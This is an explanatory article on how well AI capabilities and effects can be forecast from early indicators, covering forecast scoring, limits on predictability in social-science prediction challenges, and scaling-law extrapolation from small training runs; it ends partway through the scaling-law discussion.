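# How Predictable AI Capabilities and Effects Are from Early Indicators, and Whether Data or Methods Set the Limit

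## What is being predicted, from what, and how is accuracy scored?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and what effects they will have on the world. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice back to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, and counts twelve major surveys from 2006 up to its own. It defines a target as the thing a forecaster tries to predict, which must be specified precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. It defines an indicator as a variable with existing data that a forecaster can extrapolate. So an early indicator is a number available today that stands in for a target nobody can observe yet.

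### Capabilities and effects

Some predictions are about capabilities, or what a system can do, such as its score on a set of exam questions, the length of a programming job it can finish, or its first win over a world chess champion. Others are about effects, or changes outside the system, such as hours saved, jobs gained or lost, number of users, revenue and harm.

An AI capability can precede its effects by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes three stages (language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers checked it). First, the capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Then people build it into products and workflows. Finally, productivity, labour markets or national security change measurably. When American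 factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which shows fast adoption but not how soon measurable effects will follow. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

Survey forecasts vary greatly with what respondents are asked to predict. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues in one place attribute the gap to the second target requiring deployment as well as capability, and in another list it among the effects of question wording. The wording explanation should be taken seriously, since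 69 years is a long gap to attribute to deployment alone.

### How a language model is trained, and what a benchmark is

Most current forecasts concern language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. The loss is a penalty, averaged over the text, that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, using billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because the network runs on every example, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats compute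 as proportional to parameters times data. For instance, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens took about 10²³ FLOP, which is six or seven operations per parameter per token.

Pre-training is only the first stage. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers, and may let it compute for longer before it replies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements have come increasingly from these later steps since January 2025. Pre-training loss does not measure those improvements.

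A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models, including models from different years. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Forecasters like benchmarks because they produce dated numerical scores, but those scores may not show how well a model does practical work.

### The early indicators

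Small training runs give the shortest-range capability forecasts, which look one training run ahead, or weeks to months. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve relating their loss to compute, and extends it to predict the loss of a large model before training it. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), the public page of one model in the open research suite Delphi, reports such a forecast for the 25-billion-parameter model above. The forecast drew on runs that used 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

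Trends across finished systems are used to forecast further ahead. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and concluded that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception in a mostly poor record, and suggest that it worked because a chess rating is a much more specific target than "machine intelligence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, applies the same method to software tasks. At that point, AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the length of task they could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend held, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several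 days by 2030. Analysts also extend trends in inputs such as training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models and is commonly projected to 2030.

Forecasts can also come from plain judgement. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recounts that a 2022 tournament on global risks asked participants to predict scores for 2024 and 2030 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

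The indicators for effects are more varied. Forecasters use trials of AI tools on real tasks to predict short-term productivity. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a software company that wants to know how many working hours a coding assistant will save it over the next six months. Some studies in the *International AI Safety Report* found that developers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, but another found that experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex ones. Adoption figures are available quickly, and forecasters use them as an early sign of productivity gains, which may take decades to appear if AI follows the same pattern as electricity. Analysts have also tracked the revenue of AI companies since 2023. Revenue affects whether investors will keep funding larger training runs through the rest of the decade, so it is an effect that in turn influences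 capabilities.

For jobs, the best-known indicator is the make-up of occupations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used it to estimate that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation "in the coming decades", which is very hard to score because it gives no date. Predictions of harm are even harder to score. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That is a warning sign about cyberattacks, but it comes with no timeframe, and the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

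### Backtests and registered forecasts

Researchers can test an indicator with a backtest or a registered forecast. In a backtest, they apply the method to past data, withhold the later data, and compare the prediction with what happened. For example, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) fits scaling laws to 81 small training runs and tests them on seven large held-out runs, at up to 300 times the compute. In a registered forecast, they record the prediction before the outcome exists, as Marin did.

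Backtests are quick, but they tend to overstate accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how information from after the forecast date can leak into them. The paper is about AI forecasters, but most of the problems would also affect backtests of humans or formulas. One problem is how questions are chosen. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and that in 2025 a researcher included the question in a backtest because its answer was known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A forecaster aware of the test date could work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another.

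The data can also leak information from after the forecast date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 brings up the city's Institute of Virology near the top, because the search engine ranks old pages using present knowledge. In 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases now hold only the new figures, so a trading rule tested on their data for 2000 uses numbers that no trader had at the time. Statistical agencies also revise output and employment figures, so forecasts of AI's economic effects face the same risk.

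Even when data are held back from fitting, a researcher who has already seen how the large models turned out can choose a formula that happens to suit them. Registering forecasts before the results are known prevents this, but then scoring has to wait. Nobody can score the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2030 until 2030, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

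### Scoring a probability

When the forecast is a quantity, such as a loss, the error is the difference between the predicted and actual values. Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

A raw score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that any forecaster ought to beat. If events of some type happen with frequency b and a forecaster always answers b, the expected Brier score is b(1 − b). That gives 0.25 for coin-flip events and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so a forecaster can get a good average score just by answering questions about rare events. Skill corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better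 than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for AI because, where benchmark scores rise every year, almost anyone can beat "no change", while "the trend continues" is harder to beat.

Suppose two forecasters predict the same two events, and only one of the events happens. The first forecaster gives both events a 90% chance, the second gives both 60%, and the baseline is 50% for each.

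| Forecast on both events | Score, event happens | Score, event does not happen | Average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 50% (baseline) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The bold forecaster scores slightly better on the first event and much worse on the second, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Neither forecaster scores better than someone who says 50% each time. Over a long series, the bold forecaster could easily come out ahead. Forecasting 90% gives the better score if more than three quarters of such events happen, and if nine in ten happen, the bold forecaster averages 0.09 and the other averages 0.18.

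Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds. Someone else gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecast looks badly calibrated on this one conclave, but it is clearly more useful. It also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

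### Surprises, and questions that move together

The table also shows why one surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster. If the forecaster who says 90% is exactly right about the odds, the chance of at least one miss over ten unrelated events is still 65%. A critic who picks out the miss afterwards has found something that good forecasting routinely produces. The miss does count somewhat against the forecaster, since it is four times as likely if the true chance was 60% as if it was 90%. But someone who had good grounds to favor the bolder forecaster by odds of ten to one before the miss would still favor them by five to two afterwards.

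Many questions measure accuracy better than one, provided their outcomes are independent. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election in between. In a simplified version, the race is even, and ten questions all resolve "yes" if one candidate wins and "no" if the other does. A forecaster who reports the true odds answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who answers 90% to every question scores either 0.01 or 0.81. The second forecaster does much worse on average, but half the time scores far better, because one lucky guess about the election makes all ten answers look right.

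Under the standard formula for the discount, n questions whose scores all have correlation r with one another carry about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent questions, and ten with a correlation of 1 count as one. Correlation is a serious problem for AI forecasts. When developers learned to train models to reason step by step, scores in mathematics, coding and science rose together, so a forecaster who had missed that development would have been wrong on many benchmark questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event determines all the results.

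Even a fair score over many independent questions does not show what caused the errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will achieve some benchmark result, and none does. A laboratory may have known of an obstacle and not published it, the forecaster may have misread public evidence, or the 90% may have been correct and the less likely outcome occurred. The Brier score is 0.81 in all three cases, but more disclosure would help only in the first and better methods only in the second. One clue to the cause, from Sarma and colleagues, is that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Two different probabilities for one event cannot both be the best use of the same information, so if the data really are the same, at least part of the error comes from how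 people use them.

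## What sets the limit on how well anything can be predicted?

Squared error splits exactly into a part that comes from missing information and a part that comes from using the available information badly. Let X be the information set, meaning everything the forecaster may use. Let Y be the outcome and f(X) the prediction. Now group together all the cases that look identical on X. Each group has an average outcome, E[Y|X], and the outcomes within the group spread around that average with variance Var(Y|X). Averaging over all cases gives:

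expected squared error = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the first term irreducible error and the second learning error. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among cases that the forecaster cannot tell apart. It does not depend on the prediction f, so no method can change it. Learning error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for those cases.

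The formula comes from splitting the miss Y − f(X) into (Y − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − f(X)) and squaring it. This gives the two terms above plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the outcomes' deviations from the average cancel out within each group.

The formula applies directly to the Brier score, which is a squared error. Suppose an indicator is high half the time and low the other half, and the event has an 80% chance of happening when the indicator is high and a 30% chance when it is low. The irreducible error is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.185.

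| Forecast when the indicator is high / low | Irreducible error | Learning error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 30% | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 60% / 50% | 0.185 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
| 55% / 55% (ignores the indicator) | 0.185 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |

A better method can reduce the error of the forecaster who says 60% and 50% by at most 0.04. With the last row as the baseline, even the perfect forecaster has a skill of only 0.25, which is the highest possible with this indicator.

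Reducing the error further requires a new indicator. Suppose one splits the 80% group into two equal halves, and the event always happens in one half and happens 60% of the time in the other. The irreducible error then falls from 0.185 to 0.165. It falls because the forecaster has more information, even though the event itself is no less random than before.

### More cases or more features

When a forecast is poor, people often ask for more data. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this can mean more cases (past examples to learn from) or more features (facts recorded about each example). Adding cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding features reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because it divides the same cases into smaller groups.

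The worked example shows how large the learning error can be. Suppose the forecaster has 96 past cases and estimates each group's chance from how often the event happened in it. The expected learning error for a group is its variance divided by its number of cases. With two groups of 48, this adds about 0.004, and the forecaster scores 0.189. Adding four yes-or-no features unrelated to the event splits the cases into 32 groups of three, which raises the learning error to about 0.062 and the score to 0.247. That is barely better than ignoring every feature and stating the base rate.

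Practical methods do better than this by pooling similar groups and dropping features that look useless, but they need cases to find out which features those are. The limits set by data and methods are therefore hard to separate. A shortage of cases causes learning error, which a better method can partly reduce, and a method that copes with many features lets the forecaster use information that would otherwise make predictions worse. More cases also help only if they resemble the ones to be predicted. If the 80% group becomes a 60% group, a forecaster who had learned the old figure perfectly now has a learning error of 0.04 in that group, no matter how many old cases they learned from.

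### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists have tried to measure these errors for real lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used the common task method, in which many teams predict the same hidden outcomes from the same data and the organisers score them by the same rule. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, and tested the children at home, which produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine.

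The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest. This was easier than forecasting from the early data alone, because they could learn from other families' results at 15.

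Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored them by R², which is skill with the average outcome as the baseline. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries beat this regression only slightly, and many did worse.

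The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most divergent entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining entries did not substantially improve the predictions. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

A substantial part of the remaining error may be learning error that every team shared, rather than irreducible error, because they all learned from the same 2,000 or so families. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions for reading low scores like these as a bound on predictability. One is that there must be a wide enough range of methods, and enough cases, for the best entry to come close to the best possible prediction from those features. That is doubtful with so few families and 12,942 features. Lundberg and colleagues note that even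 if each feature took only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 features, and allowed them to interact only in pairs, would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

The low scores extended beyond the six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to train up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on the single most informative feature was 0.01.

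One exception was the teenager's height, for which the full procedure reached an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a regression on sex alone. But the simple regression also reached 0.62 when given one handpicked feature, the child's height percentile at age nine, so the improvement did not require a complex method. Cantrell and colleagues used only 2,121 families, however, so their results do not rule out the possibility that a shortage of cases limited the predictions. They also did not test newer models already trained on many other tables of data.

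### What the survey missed

To see where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and held 114 interviews with 73 people. They chose many of the children because their grades had turned out far above or far below the best entry's prediction. The main interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades.

Salganik and Edin report that a girl they call Bella had a predicted grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but an actual average of 1.50. Her father had died and her mother had become depressed since the last survey that the teams could use. A boy they call Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and an actual average of 1.75. In the term when the study recorded his grades, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. These events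 happened after the children were nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them.

Only a later forecast would have helped with Bella, but other errors involved things that a survey could have measured. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her and her mother a home. The survey had not measured this support, so a longer questionnaire might have helped. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At nine she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which put her in the same group as children with far milder troubles. A finer scale might have distinguished her from them.

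These stories show how irreducible error can arise, but they are weak evidence about how much there was, because the interviewers asked people to explain outcomes they already knew. A father's death is a convincing explanation for falling grades, but other children may lose a parent and do well at school, and a model has to predict their grades too. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra features that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

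The limit also depends on what is being predicted. Charles's bad term would have mattered less if the target had been an average over several years. Cantrell and colleagues found a modest difference of this kind. Composite scales, which combine several survey answers, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

### Identical starts and different endings

Nobody can rerun Bella's adolescence to see how often it goes badly. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) studied a problem with far more data, then used a simulated version that could be rerun. The task was to predict how many times people would repost a tweet containing a link, using only information available before it was posted. The data included 852 million tweets from February 2015.

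Predictions of how well a tweet would do had an R² below 0.05 when they used only features of its content. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the success of the user's past tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with no features missing. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is chance. It would be a stronger sign if they could tell which features they lacked, because the small gains from known features are little guide to what unknown ones would add.

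The simulation deals with this problem by making everything known. In its network of seven million users, posts spread like an infection. A post's quality is represented by its reproduction number, the average number of people who catch it from each person who has it. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of starting user and quality and measured how much their sizes differed. Because the starting conditions are identical within each combination, any differences in size must be due to chance.

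When all posts had the same quality, within the range that best matched Twitter, perfect knowledge of the starting conditions gave an R² of 0.93. When quality varied by just 15% around an average reproduction number of 0.2, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because better posts produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more. Error in the forecaster's estimate of the reproduction number also lowers R². When that number was 0.3 for every post, increasing the error from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

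The 0.60 bound applies to the simulated network, and a small change in one assumption lowered it from 0.93. The difference between 0.48 and 0.60 therefore doesn't measure how much predictions could improve. The simulation does show that a simple process can start from identical conditions, with nothing hidden from the forecaster, and still produce very different outcomes.

Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts made after a cascade had begun, which are usually much more accurate. They compare these to predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend. By then, forecasters can already see the effects of some of the luck. This is also true of many early indicators, such as early adoption figures for a new product, so a forecast based on them may succeed even if no one could have picked the winner beforehand.

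### Irreducible relative to what?

Error that looks like chance now may be predictable a week later, when more information is available. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) accordingly argues that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. The paper separates epistemic error, which more knowledge could in theory remove, from aleatoric error, which no information available in advance could remove. Epistemic error arises when a model only approximates the true relationship between features and outcome, when the outcome is measured badly, or when features are missing or poorly measured.

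The error from missing Lola's helpful neighbour is irreducible in Lundberg and colleagues' scheme, because the survey did not record her, but epistemic in Yan and Rahal's, because a better survey could have. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can list every feature that might one day be measurable, so nobody can know how much of the error is truly aleatoric. They therefore argue that researchers should make only tentative claims about how predictable something is with current data and technology.

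This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that lives are unpredictable because 160 teams failed with this survey. It doesn't undermine the formula, which included X from the start, and Lundberg and colleagues themselves say that changing the task can change irreducible error. The limit for a given information set is also still useful, because someone making a forecast today needs to know what today's information allows and can't use features that may be measured later.

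The objection also gives no reason to expect that better data will bring accurate predictions. Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future" and point to new methods applied to government records. This is a conjecture, and a large Dutch study of births has since tested something close to it.

### Estimating a ceiling from the data

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for estimating the ceiling on predictability for a given information set. According to the review, such an estimate is useful in practice because further work on prediction methods is wasted if the best existing one is already near the ceiling, even when its accuracy is low.

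In simple data, the limit on prediction can be estimated from pairs of cases with identical features. Half the average squared difference between the paired outcomes, taken over many pairs, equals the irreducible error. In the worked example, two cases with the same indicator value have different outcomes 37% of the time, so the irreducible error is half of 0.37, or 0.185. This method needs no model, but it does need matching pairs, and there are none among families with 12,942 recorded features. The researcher then has to decide which cases are similar enough to compare, which requires modelling assumptions.

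Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, estimate the limit on prediction by comparing similar cases. Their method uses the true outcomes to find the predictions with the smallest total error, under the rule that similar cases must get similar predictions. It treats that error as the minimum for every other model. For example, if two students with the same college record go on to earn $90,000 and $50,000, any single prediction for both must miss by at least $40,000 in total. The resulting bounds were typically within 10% of the true model's performance, but this is not guaranteed. The rule assumes that a small change in the features cannot produce a large change in the prediction, so it could fail when an outcome jumps at some threshold.

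For sequences, such as the places a person visits, researchers instead use entropy, a measure of how random the sequence is. In one study of phone locations that Anderson and Bjarnadottir describe, the best predictions were right 87% of the time, against an estimated maximum of 88%. That maximum applies to predictions based only on where the phone has been, so predictions that also used the owner's calendar might well beat it.

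### Four tests

Without a trustworthy estimate of the ceiling, researchers can still study the error by varying the method while keeping the data fixed, adding cases, adding features, or repeating the same process and measuring the spread of results. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing all of this in predicting whether Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, given data up to the end of 2020.

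The 147 researchers who took part had a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group of them also used government registers covering nearly six million. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better) and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The formula does not divide F1 exactly, because F1 is not a squared error, but the same reasoning applies.

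Varying the method made little difference. On the register data, a fairly standard method that combines many decision trees scored highest, at 0.59. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57, as did a version of life2vec, one of the new approaches Yan and Rahal had cited, which represents a life as a sequence of events. The top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. If one method had done much better, that would have proved that the others had learning error, but agreement proves less because the methods may share a weakness.

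The best register model scored only 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, but adding cases brought only marginal gains beyond about 100,000 people. This flattening means that more of the same data will not help that model much, but the model could still have learning error. In the worked example, a forecaster who always gives the same answer for both values of the indicator will still have a learning error of 0.0625 after a million cases.

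The features mattered more. The best survey model scored 0.76, well above the best register model. Part of that lead arose because births were more common in the survey sample, and after adjusting for this, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. When both models made predictions for the same people, the survey model still had the lower squared error, even though it had learned from fewer than a thousand people and the register model from about four million. Much of the advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression on those answers alone scored 0.64, and the best survey models became much worse without them. The survey test covered only 395 people, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

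Repeating a process gives the most direct evidence of how much chance affects the outcome. Researchers can train the same small AI model several times, but they can't rerun three years of Dutch family life, so Sivak and colleagues simulated it. In their simulation, whether someone has a child depends only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determines the month of conception, whether the pregnancy succeeds, and whether contraception fails. A model given age, partnership and intentions reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many of the simulated births resulted from failed contraception.

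The best real model scored 0.76, well below the simulation's ceiling. The researchers lacked information such as health records and genetic data, which may explain some of the gap. Some of it may also come from chance events that the simulation left out, such as a couple splitting up or one of them losing a job. If so, the true ceiling is lower. But the ceiling could instead be higher, because some of the variation in fertility that the simulation treats as luck may have causes that doctors could one day measure.

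## Do small training runs predict how large models will perform?

Small training runs can predict a much larger model's loss closely. They predict its average score over many tasks fairly well, and its score on a single task much less reliably. All these forecasts start from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

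L(p,d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The floor, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict text, since many words could follow "My favourite colour is". The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants ζ and η set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents ι and κ set how quickly they shrink as parameters and data increase. If ι is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much extra loss from its limited size.

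The floor is like the previous section's irreducible error, where the information set is the preceding text. The two penalties are like learning error. But all three are errors the model makes in predicting text, not errors a forecaster makes in predicting the model's loss.

### Fitting the formula

To fit a scaling law, researchers train a grid of small models. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They recorded each model's loss, averaged over its last few saved copies to reduce noise. They then used a standard optimisation program to adjust the formula's five constants until its losses were as close as possible to the measured ones. To forecast a large model's loss, they put its p and d into the fitted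 formula.

The same formula shows how loss falls as compute, about 6pd, increases. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can add parameters only by using less data. The loss is lowest where ι times the size penalty equals κ times the data penalty. If the developer always chooses this split, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −ικ/(ι+κ). If ι and κ are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times as much compute.

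The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a compute-only version of the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. But the report does not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

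OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

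This forecast was registered in advance, but it covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve. There is no pass rate to extrapolate for problems they never solve, which are the ones where a warning would be most useful. OpenAI also reports that a trend reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where models had been getting worse as they grew but GPT-4 did well.

### Poor tuning and uncertain floors

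Before training a model, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* examined how much this choice affects a scaling law. It fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, tested the laws on models with up to 268 million, and varied how many combinations of settings it tried at each size.

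With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need so many tries because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including one this good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Someone who tries four combinations at every size will make the smallest models look worse than they are, and this tuning error will appear in the formula as an effect of size.

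Mistakes in extrapolating from small training runs can affect how developers build large models. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early language models on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that especially affect small models, including how to count parameters and tune hyperparameters at each size.

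This part of the error comes from method, and fixing it takes fairly little compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if data grow in proportion to parameters. Lowering the learning rate over the course of training also cut the squared error on the test models by 98%.

Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. When the researchers fitted laws to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different estimates of the floor. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let C be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose the available runs go up to C = 100.

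| Formula | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 10,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 + 2/C^0.1 | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 2 + 1.5/C^0.147 | 3.50 | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.39 | 2.20 |

Over the available runs, the formulas differ by at most about 0.02, which a little noise could hide. At a million times the smallest run's compute, they differ by 0.20, because one has a floor of 1.5 and the other a floor of 2.

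Uncertainty about the floor can change which model design looks better. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, one with a rescaling step before each block of calculations and one with it after. Rescaling first worked better at the sizes tested. It is predicted to stay ahead at larger sizes if the two designs have the same floor, but the other design is predicted to overtake it eventually if each floor is fitted separately.

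Estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve starts to flatten, so forecasters need larger runs, which are expensive. Marin's forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model may have been so accurate because the runs used to fit it went up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far more than training a model with a few million parameters normally takes.

### From loss to task scores

Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Researchers therefore often use a scaling law to predict the large model's loss, then use a second curve, fitted to smaller models, to convert that loss into a task score.

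In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 104 models trained on three collections of text. For the second step they used error = m − k·e^(−γL), where L is the loss and m, k and γ are fitted constants, so a lower loss gives a lower error rate. They predicted the losses of two large models to within 0.7%, using about 300 times less compute than training those models took. To predict task errors, they used 20 times less compute. The table gives the percentage by which their predictions missed the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

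| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

HellaSwag, the hardest task to predict, asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The average score across tasks was much easier to predict, probably because prediction errors on different tasks partly cancelled out.

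The errors for the average are also very small partly because of which tasks and models were used. Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. They also needed a fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, to fit the second curve. Without that model, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

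Bhagia and colleagues tried to improve predictions of performance on individual tasks by replacing general loss with task loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, since weak models score near chance and strong ones approach 100%. They used small models to predict the performance of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the larger two.

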